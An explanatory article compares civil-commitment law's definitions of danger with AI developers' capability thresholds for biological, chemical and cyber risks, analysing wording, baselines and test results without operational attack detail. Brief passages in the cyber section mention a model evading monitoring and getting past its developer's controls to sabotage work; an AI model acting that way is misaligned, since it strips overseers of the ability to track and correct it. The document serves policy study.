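# How dangerous-capability thresholds for restricting AI model release are defined

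## How rules restrict people and AI models before harm is done

A dangerous-capability threshold is a written description of something an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, that calls for safeguards or for withholding the model. AI developers write these thresholds into their published policies, and some legislators now require them to. The thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and concern severe harms such as an attack with a biological weapon. A developer whose model meets the description should act before the harm happens.

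Legislators have long written rules that restrict people before harm is done. Under civil commitment law, a court can order someone confined or treated because they have a mental disorder and are considered dangerous, not as punishment for a crime. Some statutes define danger by a listed offence, others by violent conduct or a threat. People who draft AI thresholds face many of the same choices of wording, which determine who or what a rule covers.

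Every rule that restricts people or AI models before harm is done relies on a prediction, so its drafter has to decide in advance which facts will count as signs of future harm. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 would seriously injure someone within a year, and that a test flags 80 percent of those 50 but also 10 percent of the other 950. A court that confined everyone flagged would hold 135 people, 95 of whom would have hurt nobody, and would leave 10 dangerous people free. A narrower rule would usually confine fewer harmless people but leave more dangerous people free.

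Nobody can yet calculate this risk for AI models. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures, but AI developers have little such data and may face new kinds of failure. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives this as a reason why most companies describe capabilities instead of estimating risk. The brief also argues for setting thresholds early, because decisions become ad hoc without them and some safeguards take a long time to build.

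Tests can still miss a dangerous capability or wrongly indicate one. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that a model that fails a test may succeed with different prompts, further training or better tools. A pass can also mislead, because the model may only be repeating solutions it memorised. Some developers therefore leave a safety margin by acting when a dangerous capability seems near, accepting that they will restrict some models that do not have it.

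### Civil commitment and the case of Kenneth Donaldson

In the United States, civil commitment is mainly a matter of state law. *Involuntary Civil Commitment* (Rogers, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, describes two powers that states rely on, *parens patriae*, the duty to care for people who cannot care for themselves, and the police power, the responsibility for public order and safety. States relied mostly on the first until the mid-1970s and more on the second afterwards, which made danger the central question. A typical statute now requires that a person have a mental disorder and, because of it, be a danger to self or others, so it does not cover a dangerous person who has no mental disorder.

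These definitions developed as limits on a power that officials and families already used freely. In 1860, an Illinois husband could have his wife committed without evidence of any mental health problem, as Rogers recounts in the case of Elizabeth Packard. Before the 1960s, institutions tended to confine people with mental disorders routinely, according to Open Oregon's textbook chapter *9.2 Fundamentals of Civil Commitment*.

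The leading case on the danger element is the U.S. Supreme Court's *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975). In January 1957 a Florida judge committed Kenneth Donaldson, whose father thought he had delusions, to a state hospital, which kept him for nearly 15 years. Witnesses testified without contradiction that he had never been a danger to others. J. B. O'Connor, the superintendent for most of that time, conceded that he knew of no dangerous act. A halfway house offered to take Donaldson in, and a college friend offered four times, but O'Connor refused every offer. The hospital confined Donaldson without real treatment, for long periods in a room with 60 patients.

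Part of the problem was the drafting. The Florida statute allowed an incompetent person to be confined if this was needed "to prevent self-injury or violence to others". The order that sent Donaldson to the hospital added "or to insure proper treatment", so a harmless man could qualify. The justices found it unclear whether the statute itself required a person to be dangerous. The statute also provided no court procedure for a person who was still incompetent to win release by showing that he was no longer dangerous.

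The Court held unanimously that a state cannot "confine without more a nondangerous individual" who can live safely in freedom, alone or with the help of willing family or friends. It also held that even a lawful confinement has to end once the ground for it has gone. The justices were fairly generous to the state in defining danger. In a footnote, they counted a person as "dangerous to himself" if he is helpless to avoid the ordinary hazards of freedom, even if there is no risk of suicide.

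The justices did not decide whether a state may confine a harmless person in order to treat him, or whether dangerous patients have a right to treatment, and they never defined the "more" in "without more". Lawyers have read the case differently ever since. *Constitutional Law*, Burnstein's note in the *Washington Law Review*, limited the holding to hospitals that provide only custodial care. Rogers reads it more broadly, as barring the commitment of patients who are not a danger to themselves or others. The narrower reading fits the opinion better, since the justices expressly set aside the question of treatment.

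In practice the broad reading has prevailed. Legislatures made danger a requirement for commitment, and judges have tended to take this to mean danger at the time of the hearing, according to Open Oregon's *9.4 Legal Limits on Civil Commitment*. In most states, a person who has stopped taking medication and will probably become dangerous in a few weeks therefore likely can't be committed. Critics argue that this rule makes people wait for help until they are dangerous. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026) links narrower criteria to more homelessness and more contact with the criminal justice system among people with mental illness, though overstretched community services are also partly responsible. It examines reforms in New York, California and Minnesota amid a wider move to broaden eligibility again.

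### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. In the extreme case, they undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments were voluntary, and each company was to set its own thresholds, with input from governments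 "as appropriate". By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now legally requires part of what the companies promised, as large developers there must publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

Most frameworks use what the Carnegie Endowment primer, whose author helped develop the idea, calls the if-then form. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place; if they are not ready, the developer delays release or further development. The form's appeal is partly political, because people who expect a dangerous capability next year and people who never expect it can agree to the same commitment. The second group expects to have to do little more than some testing. The form suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up from many small incidents, and the primer acknowledges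 that voluntary commitments are unlikely to stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities.

Three frameworks come up most often:

- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, with a High and a Critical threshold for each.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in version 2.2, which the company has since replaced, paired each "Capability Threshold" with a set of "Required Safeguards".
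- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in version 3.0, uses "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, for machine-learning research and for misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Companies revise these texts often. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. Two weeks later, the company applied the framework to its model Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes as its first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A formal decision that a model meets a threshold is called a designation. More recently, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. That would be a different kind of trigger, because perplexity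 measures general ability and does not describe any harm.

### From internal use to open weights

A threshold restricts access to a model, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model inside isolated computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. The third stage is external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wanted more time to meet its safety standards.

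A developer may deploy a model externally in stages, first to a few vetted customers and then to the public through a website or a programming interface. At both stages the model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. The last stage is to publish the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A thief who copies the weights can do the same, so a framework needs rules on guarding them as well as rules on release.

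One capability can call for different treatment at different stages. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the High threshold, and also during development for a model at the Critical threshold, even if the company never plans to release it. Similarly, according to the Carnegie primer, some risks may justify tighter control of a model that stays on the developer's computers without justifying a ban on publishing its weights, because open models bring large benefits.

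### The five parts of a danger definition

Any definition of danger, for a person or a model, has five parts: the subject (whom or what the rule covers), the trigger (the fact that makes the rule apply), the harm the drafter fears, the evidence that the trigger is present, and the consequence (what happens once the rule applies). A drafter may spread these parts over several provisions. If the drafter leaves one unstated, whoever applies the rule has to supply it.

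Two short clauses illustrate the parts. The first, from an Arizona statute that Rogers quotes, concerns an application for a court-ordered evaluation, the initial step towards commitment. The second is OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical capability, as METR reproduces it.

| Part | Arizona clause | OpenAI threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A person with "a mental disorder" | A model that the framework covers |
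| Trigger | Being "a danger" as a result of the disorder | Ability to give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Harm | Harm "to self or to others", of no stated kind or size | Creation of "known biological or chemical threats" |
| Evidence | An allegation, which "any responsible individual" may bring | Not in the clause; the framework elsewhere provides for tests of capability |
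| Consequence | A court-ordered evaluation | Not in the clause; the framework elsewhere requires safeguards before deployment |

The Arizona clause doesn't specify an act, a threat or a period of time, so almost everything depends on how the evaluators and the judge understand "danger". OpenAI's threshold is far more specific about the harm and about who receives the help. It also measures the model's contribution against a baseline of the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI used today's tools as the baseline, the same model would seem to add less, because novices can now use other AI models.

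The Arizona clause concerns what the person might do, whereas the harm under OpenAI's threshold depends on a second party, the novice, whom the framework does not restrain. A model can meet the threshold even if no malicious person ever uses it.

Drafters of AI rules can choose triggers other than capability. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes capability thresholds from those based on training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), estimated risk, or outcomes, where the developer lists harms it will not tolerate and the scenarios that lead to them. Compute is the easiest to measure but the crudest, because a compute threshold can miss a small harmful model and catch a large benign one. The forum would use it only as a first filter. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lets developers consider propensities, meaning what a model tends to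 do rather than what it can do.

### Where the comparison stops

The comparison between mental health law and AI companies' rules concerns how they are drafted, and the two have separate histories. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's standards for handling dangerous biological materials. OpenAI credits METR's 2023 proposal and international risk-management standards. Neither company claims to have borrowed from mental health law.

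A person facing commitment has a constitutional right to liberty, notice and a hearing. A model has no such rights, and under the voluntary frameworks the developer judges its own product. Mistakes also do different kinds of harm. Florida wrongly confined a man for nearly 15 years, whereas a developer that wrongly holds back a model loses revenue and the public loses whatever good the model would have done. This difference is a reason to accept more false alarms for models than any court should accept for people, though the loss from holding back a model can be large.

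Confining a dangerous person in a hospital contains all the danger that person poses, but an AI model can exist in many copies, and its developer can restrict only the copies it holds. Other companies can also usually build the same capability more cheaply as time passes.

Releasing a committed patient restores a freedom that the state took away, and a court can commit the person again if the danger returns. Releasing a model exposes other people to the risk, and no one can recall the weights once they are public. A person is free until the state proves its case, so the state has to let the person go when the evidence is inconclusive. But under a procedure like OpenAI's, a model stays at its current stage until a review lets it advance, so inconclusive evidence means the developer has to keep holding it back.

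## Capability to help people make biological or chemical weapons

Most frontier safety frameworks contain a threshold for help with biological or chemical weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares six companies' definitions and finds that a model typically crosses the threshold if it significantly helps people with little scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. The exact wording varies, so a model can meet one company's definition but not another's, sometimes because of a single "and" or "or".

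Most of these definitions depend on uplift, which is how much more someone can achieve with the model than without it. Testers measure uplift against a baseline, which is the tools and knowledge they assume the person already has.

### The wording in force

OpenAI's thresholds come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called that framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin reports that the company is rewriting the framework because it no longer fits the systems under development. OpenAI was still using it on October 30. That day the company launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, and rated it High for biological and chemical capability, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

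Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has one threshold for non-novel weapons (CB-1) and one for novel weapons (CB-2). Google DeepMind's wording in the table comes from version 2.0 of its framework, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in May 2025. Google DeepMind has since issued version 3.0, so that row is a guide to its approach and may not match the current text.

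| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model must do | Weapon, and stage reached | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create" the threat | "Known biological or chemical threats"; creation | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical, by helping an expert | An expert | "Enable" | "A highly dangerous novel threat vector"; development | None stated |
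| OpenAI, Critical, by working alone | Nobody; the model is connected to tools and equipment | "Complete" the work "without human intervention" | "A regulated or novel biological threat"; the full engineering or synthesis cycle | None stated |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Significantly help" | Chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages"; creating or obtaining, and deploying | None stated |
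| Anthropic, novel weapons | "A well-resourced team" | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier | Novel weapons "with potential for catastrophic harm"; from design to dissemination | The best AI models of 2023, given as an example |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | "A low-resourced actor" | "Significantly assist" with "dual-use scientific protocols" | "A substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | None stated |

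### Novices, experts and well-funded teams

OpenAI uses "novice" more narrowly than usual, for someone who already has some technical background. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Neither definition covers a complete layperson. This probably matters little, because a model that could guide a layperson through the work would almost certainly help a graduate too. More importantly, a model that helps graduates but not laypeople can meet both thresholds.

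Other companies divided people differently. Amazon's text of May 2025 referred to "a non-subject matter expert", which would include a physicist with a doctorate. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 classified people by their resources rather than their knowledge, so it covered an expert with no money but not a rich beginner. Microsoft combined the person's skill with the type of weapon. For a known threat, it rated a model Medium if the model gave some help to an expert, High if it gave meaningful help to a person with a science education, and Critical if it made the threat much easier for a low-skilled person. The level rose as the required skill fell, which makes sense because low-skilled people far outnumber experts.

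*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why a threshold's definition has to specify who is using the model. Anyone trying to cause a given harm starts with some of what they need, such as expertise, money, materials, staff or access to a laboratory, and a model can supply some of what is missing. The same model can therefore bring a trained laboratory team within reach of a weapon while leaving a novice far from one.

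Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns well-funded expert users, which a footnote describes as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs". The current text does not require the user to be a state, so a wealthy private group would count.

A model also meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could carry out the whole production cycle on its own. Someone would presumably still have to connect the equipment and set the task, but that person would need no expertise.

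### Helping, enabling and replacing

Every company qualifies the help with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that nobody has settled what these words mean, so each developer has to judge how much help is too much, and outsiders can't easily compare the results. The word "danger" in the Arizona commitment clause has the same weakness.

OpenAI's definition also requires that the help enable the novice to create the threat. Someone who would have needed two years to succeed alone might succeed in two months with the model. The model has significantly helped that person, which fits Anthropic's wording, but it is doubtful that the model has enabled them, since they could have succeeded without it.

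"Enables" also leaves open how many novices must succeed. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. The objection is strong because those two cases call for very different precautions, and a tester can't determine from the clause where between them the threshold lies.

Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons by comparing the model with a human specialist rather than by using words of quantity. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists (on the order of hundreds of people). Specialists can picture this test and grade a model's work against their own. The test is also demanding, because a model that did nine tenths of a specialist's work would, on a literal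 reading, stay below the threshold if the team still had to recruit a specialist for the rest, even though the team would work much faster.

The word "can" also needs interpreting, because a model may know an answer but refuse to give it. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, but looser limits on what it will answer. Infobae reports that on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2 percent of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent. When refusals earned no credit, Astra scored 63.3 percent and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3 percent. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, to estimate the knowledge that a model may withhold because of safety training. By that method GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0 percent, above the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as an indication of High capability.

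OpenAI thus reads "can provide" as what the model could provide if it did not refuse. This reading is sensible for a capability threshold because refusal is a safeguard, and a developer that counted refusals as a lack of capability might conclude that the model needed no safeguards. But the method can overstate capability, because a model may refuse a question it would have answered wrongly.

### Known agents, novel agents and the path to use

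A known agent is one that people have already made or identified, so a novice has to repeat work that others have done. A novel agent has to be designed, which is why the thresholds for novel weapons mostly concern experts. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between its High and Critical levels. High capabilities add to existing routes to severe harm, whereas Critical ones open a new route "with no ready precedent". However, a model that works alone can be Critical even if it makes only a known, regulated agent.

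Recent research shows that novel designs still depend heavily on the people using the model. CSIS describes work published in August 2026 in which researchers used AI models trained on genomes to design thousands of candidate viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, of which 16 worked. The project needed expert staff, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. The same models would have been of little use to a novice but might help a well-equipped laboratory, and a threshold written only for novices would miss that kind of help.

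The High clause sets no minimum size for the weapon, although the framework as a whole addresses severe harm. Read alone, the phrase "known biological or chemical threats" could include a crude poison. Anthropic's threshold itself requires serious potential for catastrophic damage.

OpenAI names chemical threats but mostly tests for biological ones. It explains in a footnote that it prioritizes biological evaluations because the potential harm is greater, and uses them as indicators for the whole category. A model that is much better at chemistry than at biology could therefore cross the threshold without the main tests detecting it.

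The stages of an attack are acquiring materials, making the agent, putting it into a usable form and releasing it. OpenAI's High threshold stops at creation. Anthropic's non-novel threshold extends to deployment, because its text reads "create/obtain and deploy". Anthropic's earlier version was broader because it covered help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, so help with any one stage was enough.

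A model that greatly helps a novice make an agent but does not help release it would meet OpenAI's definition and Anthropic's earlier one but, on a literal reading, not Anthropic's current one. Anthropic could argue that help with the hardest stage is significant help with the whole process, and its evaluators may well read the clause that way, but the older wording made this explicit and the current wording does not. Anthropic's definition is broader in one respect, because "obtain" covers help with buying or stealing an existing weapon and "create" does not.

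Two companies also included reliability in their thresholds. In May 2025 Amazon's threshold required that a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, and one of Meta's referred to small groups that "can consistently execute" complex laboratory procedures. This wording brings the definition closer to a real attack, but it excludes a model that led only to an occasional success, which may be what people fear most for this kind of harm.

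Advice covers only part of the path to a weapon, however the drafter defines that path. The Frontier Model Forum points out that information may not be enough without a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore recommends using the novice threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

### Fixed and moving baselines

OpenAI's High threshold measures uplift against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, before the public had AI chatbots. Amazon's threshold used a moving baseline, whatever was available at the time of the test, since it counted only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

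A fixed baseline and a moving one can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose that 4 percent of novices can complete some task with the tools of 2021. One company's model raises this to 12 percent and becomes widely available. A second company then builds a model with which 13 percent succeed. The second model adds 9 percentage points relative to the tools of 2021, but only 1 relative to the tools already available when it was built. If an increase of 5 points counted as significant, the second model would cross a threshold with a fixed baseline and fall well short of one with a moving baseline.

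A serious flaw of the moving baseline is that small increases add up over time. If ten companies release models in turn, and each model raises the success rate by 4 points over the one before, the rate climbs from 4 percent to 44 percent without any model reaching the 5-point limit. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost" and gives it as a reason for choosing a fixed year as the baseline.

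The argument for a moving baseline is that withholding the second company's model would protect hardly anyone, because a malicious user could use the first company's instead. That is true if the first company's model would actually help such a user. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests is much less useful to an attacker than its test scores would indicate, and it is unclear whether Amazon's phrase "publicly available" covers such a model.

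A fixed baseline becomes less useful over time. Once ordinary models all exceed what people could do in 2021, nearly every new model crosses the threshold, which then no longer distinguishes more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. The forum therefore warns that a fixed year may be too inflexible in the long run. A fixed baseline also becomes harder to test against, because an accurate comparison requires keeping participants away from every AI tool that has appeared since, including those built into search engines.

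The choice of baseline year can also affect whether a model meets the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, which include GPT-4. A new model no better than GPT-4 would add nothing to that baseline, though it might add something to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's date is also less firm than OpenAI's, because the footnote introduces it with "e.g.", so evaluators can choose another.

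Anthropic's current threshold for non-novel weapons requires significant help but no longer states a baseline for measuring it. The earlier version compared attackers who had full access to the model with attackers who had only the online resources available in 2023, and assumed that they had funding and up to a year. Evaluators now have to decide what a person could have done without the model, and the example above shows that this decision can determine the result.

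Commitment law has no moving baseline, so a judge deciding whether a man is dangerous does not subtract the danger his neighbours pose. Comparison with rival models is relevant to what a developer should do about a dangerous model, but it is a poor way to define one, because a model can then count as safe merely because others are equally dangerous. Anthropic's policy partly separates the question of whether a model is dangerous from the question of what to do about it. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If the company uses that comparison to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and precautions compare with those of competitors.

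### A rise from 5 percent to 8 percent

Suppose 1,000 people with basic science degrees attempt a difficult laboratory task, one of several needed to make a weapon. With the baseline tools, 50 succeed, and with a new model, 80 do. This is a gain of 3 percentage points and a 60 percent increase in the success rate, but 92 percent of the people using the model still fail. None of the thresholds specifies which of these figures to use.

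Whether this result meets OpenAI's High threshold depends first on where the 5 percent comes from. The threshold measures uplift relative to the tools of 2021, so if the comparison group used today's internet, the 2021 figure may be lower and the uplift larger. It also depends on what "enables" means, because the model helped thirty more people succeed but did not enable the typical novice to do so. Finally, the participants completed one task, whereas the definition concerns creating a threat. A cautious evaluator might treat the result as a warning, but it would not show by itself that the model meets the definition.

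Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons is further from being met, because the test did not cover deployment or the scale of the damage. An evaluator could still call a 60 percent increase "significant" help with the part the test covered. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 seems to fit the laboratory task best because it referred to help with scientific protocols, but it also required a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties.

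An 8 percent success rate clearly does not meet Amazon's or Meta's definition, because a person who succeeds that rarely is neither reliable nor consistent. It also does not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold or Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, because a novice's result at a known task is no evidence about experts, well-funded teams or a model working alone.

A model that helps at every stage can raise the chance of success much more than one that helps at a single stage. If a person must complete five tasks, and the model raises the success rate for each from 5 to 8 percent, the chance of completing all five rises from about 3 in 10 million to about 3 in a million, assuming success at one task does not affect the next. That is roughly a tenfold increase, but the final chance is still tiny. If the model helps with only one of the five, the chance of completing them all rises by 60 percent.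 If the person can't get the materials, the chance stays at zero even with the model's help. Real attackers can also repeat a failed step, which raises their chances with or without the model.

A drafter could remove much of this uncertainty by stating a figure. For example, a model might cross the threshold if it at least doubles the share of science graduates who complete specified tasks within a set time, compared with graduates using specified tools. Such a rule would be easier to apply and criticise. But it would be only as good as the choice of tasks, and a developer would know exactly what result it needed to stay below.

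### Trials with novices

Experimental results have varied with the task participants were given. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The participants did not have to carry out the protocols. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the change in success rate depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 10 percent of that group had succeeded, the rate with the model would be about 34 percent.

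Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped 153 novices with practical laboratory work in a randomized trial published in February 2026. According to CSIS, the trial found no significant effect on whether participants completed a multistage laboratory task. Together, the two results suggest that improving written instructions does not readily improve laboratory work, which supports the Frontier Model Forum's caution about treating information alone as the danger.

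The trial is weaker evidence that models give novices no help. When few people succeed, 153 participants are too few to detect a modest effect. If half of them had used a model, and the true success rates had been 5 percent without it and 8 percent with it, we would expect about four successes in the first group and six in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. A trial would need roughly 1,050 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Even a careful experiment could therefore miss a real rise like the one in the worked example.

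The trial also cannot show how much newer models help novices. According to Infobae, OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 61.3 percent on tasks contributed by working scientists, compared with 44.0 percent for its predecessor. These are the company's own results, and they measure the model alone, not a novice using it in a lab. But they make it unsafe to assume that a finding from mid-2025 still holds.

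Developers have meanwhile treated newer models as having crossed the thresholds for help to novices. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* rates the model of that name High but not Critical, and its successor received the same rating. Anthropic similarly found, in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, that the model had reached the threshold for non-novel weapons but not the one for novel weapons. These decisions do not contradict the trial, because it tested older models and because developers may also designate a model as a precaution.

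Anthropic's finding on novel weapons would be much harder to check by experiment. A direct trial would need several well-funded teams of recent PhDs, some working with the model and others with one of the few hundred specialists it might replace. Nobody could safely let the teams finish the task, so evaluators have to rely on partial tests and the specialists' judgement.

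## Capability to carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research

The biological thresholds mostly describe help a model gives a person. A model that carries out a cyberattack or improves other AI models may do nearly all the work itself, so thresholds for these capabilities depend less on who uses the model and more on what it can finish alone. In this respect they are closer to commitment law, which restricts the person who poses the danger.

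A model that can break into computers can also be dangerous before any outsider has used it, because it could attack systems during testing. It may need only a network connection, whereas a novice following a model's instructions still needs materials and a laboratory. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. At the High cyber threshold, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use, which its entry for biological weapons does not. OpenAI's stated reason is that a model able to act alone for long periods and evade monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

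### The wording of OpenAI's cyber thresholds

An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to break into a system. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened system is one that its operators have made difficult to attack, for example by installing updates promptly and limiting what each user can do. OpenAI's two thresholds combine these ideas in four ways.

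| Threshold | What the model does | Target | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, first example | Automates "end-to-end cyber operations" | "Reasonably hardened targets" | Not stated |
| High, second example | Automates "discovery and exploitation" of flaws | "Operationally relevant vulnerabilities", in systems of no stated kind | Not stated |
| Critical, by finding flaws | Finds and develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | "Without human intervention" |
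| Critical, by attacking | Devises and executes "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" | "Hardened targets" | "Given only a high level desired goal" |

The High threshold covers any model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The two methods in the table are only examples, because the word "including" introduces them. A model that tricked thousands of employees into revealing their passwords might therefore meet the definition without using either method. The word "existing" is less clear, since OpenAI gives no date. If it means the bottlenecks at the time of the test, the threshold's baseline changes over time.

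The targets in the two end-to-end tests differ only in that one test says "hardened" and the other "reasonably hardened". OpenAI defines neither phrase, so a tester has to decide whether, say, a hospital with a competent security team is hardened or only reasonably hardened. The word "novel" probably separates the levels better. A model that broke into hardened systems by a well-known sequence of techniques would not meet the second Critical test, however reliably it did so. OpenAI stresses novelty because defenders can't predict novel operations.

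The first Critical test has two other vague phrases. "Many" could mean five systems or five hundred. Taken literally, "all severity levels" would exclude a model that found only the most severe flaws, because it missed the minor ones. OpenAI presumably means that the model must be able to find even the most severe flaws, which sensibly excludes a model that finds only minor ones.

OpenAI joins the two Critical tests with "or", so a model that can develop zero-day exploits crosses the threshold even if it can't plan an attack. If both tests were required, such a model would stay at High. The broader threshold seems right here, because a criminal group could easily supply the planning the model lacked.

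Neither test requires the model to decide to attack, so a person may still set the goal. But the first test allows no human intervention after that. When OpenAI designated Astra in September 2026, it described the threshold more loosely, as finding and exploiting unknown flaws without a person guiding each step. A model that needed guidance at one or two steps might meet that description but would not meet the framework's definition. The looser version was probably a summary for general readers, since OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had repeated the framework's wording almost exactly a few weeks earlier.

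### A model that sometimes completes a simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models with a simulated 32-step network attack. Suppose a tester tells a model to take over such a network, and the model completes all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, using publicly known flaws.

The model has automated an operation from end to end, so it meets OpenAI's High threshold if the simulated network counts as "reasonably hardened". The threshold does not specify a success rate, and the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, an attacker who can start again after failing has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. In a real attack, however, the first failure might alert the defenders, who could then block the way in. The same success rate is therefore much more useful to an attacker who can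 fail undetected. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the rate well, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

The same result meets neither of the Critical criteria, because the model used publicly known flaws rather than zero-days, attacked a simulated network rather than a real-world critical system, and followed a standard sequence of techniques rather than a novel strategy. This does not show that the model is below the Critical threshold, because the test gave it no opportunity to find an unknown flaw. To find out, testers would have to use copies of real, well-protected software, under strict isolation in case the model succeeded.

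An end-to-end test can also give little warning, because a modest gain in reliability at each step can turn occasional success into regular success. If every step is equally hard and failure at any step ends the attempt, a model that finishes 32 steps 30 percent of the time succeeds at each step about 96 percent of the time. Raising that to 98 percent would raise the rate of complete attacks to about 52 percent. The number of steps a model completes can therefore be more informative than whether it finishes.

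Scores on simpler tests can rise just as quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which contestants break into systems prepared for the purpose, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later. Neither score alone shows whether a model can attack a well-defended target. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold, so it did not need to settle exactly what a given score meant.

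### Cyber capability in other companies' policies

Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Hacking skill could still count indirectly, because a model that can get past its developer's controls is better able to sabotage the developer's work. But the ability to disable a country's hospitals with a cyberattack would not, on its own, cross any threshold.

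In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities, although none of the company's current thresholds would require it to restrict a model for that reason. Anthropic's policy lets it withhold models in cases its commitments do not cover, so a restriction like this one is a matter of judgement. This discretion lets a company respond to dangers that the policy's drafters did not foresee, but outsiders can't work out in advance which model it will restrict next, or what would have to change before it lifted the restriction.

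Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework treats cyberattacks as a form of misuse, so its cyber level depends on how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. A model that attacked systems without any malicious user would fit better under Google DeepMind's separate provisions on misalignment. OpenAI's Critical tests cover both cases because they describe what the model can do, regardless of whether a user directs it. A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has separate risk tiers for cyber offense and for loss of control.

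### Thresholds for automating AI research

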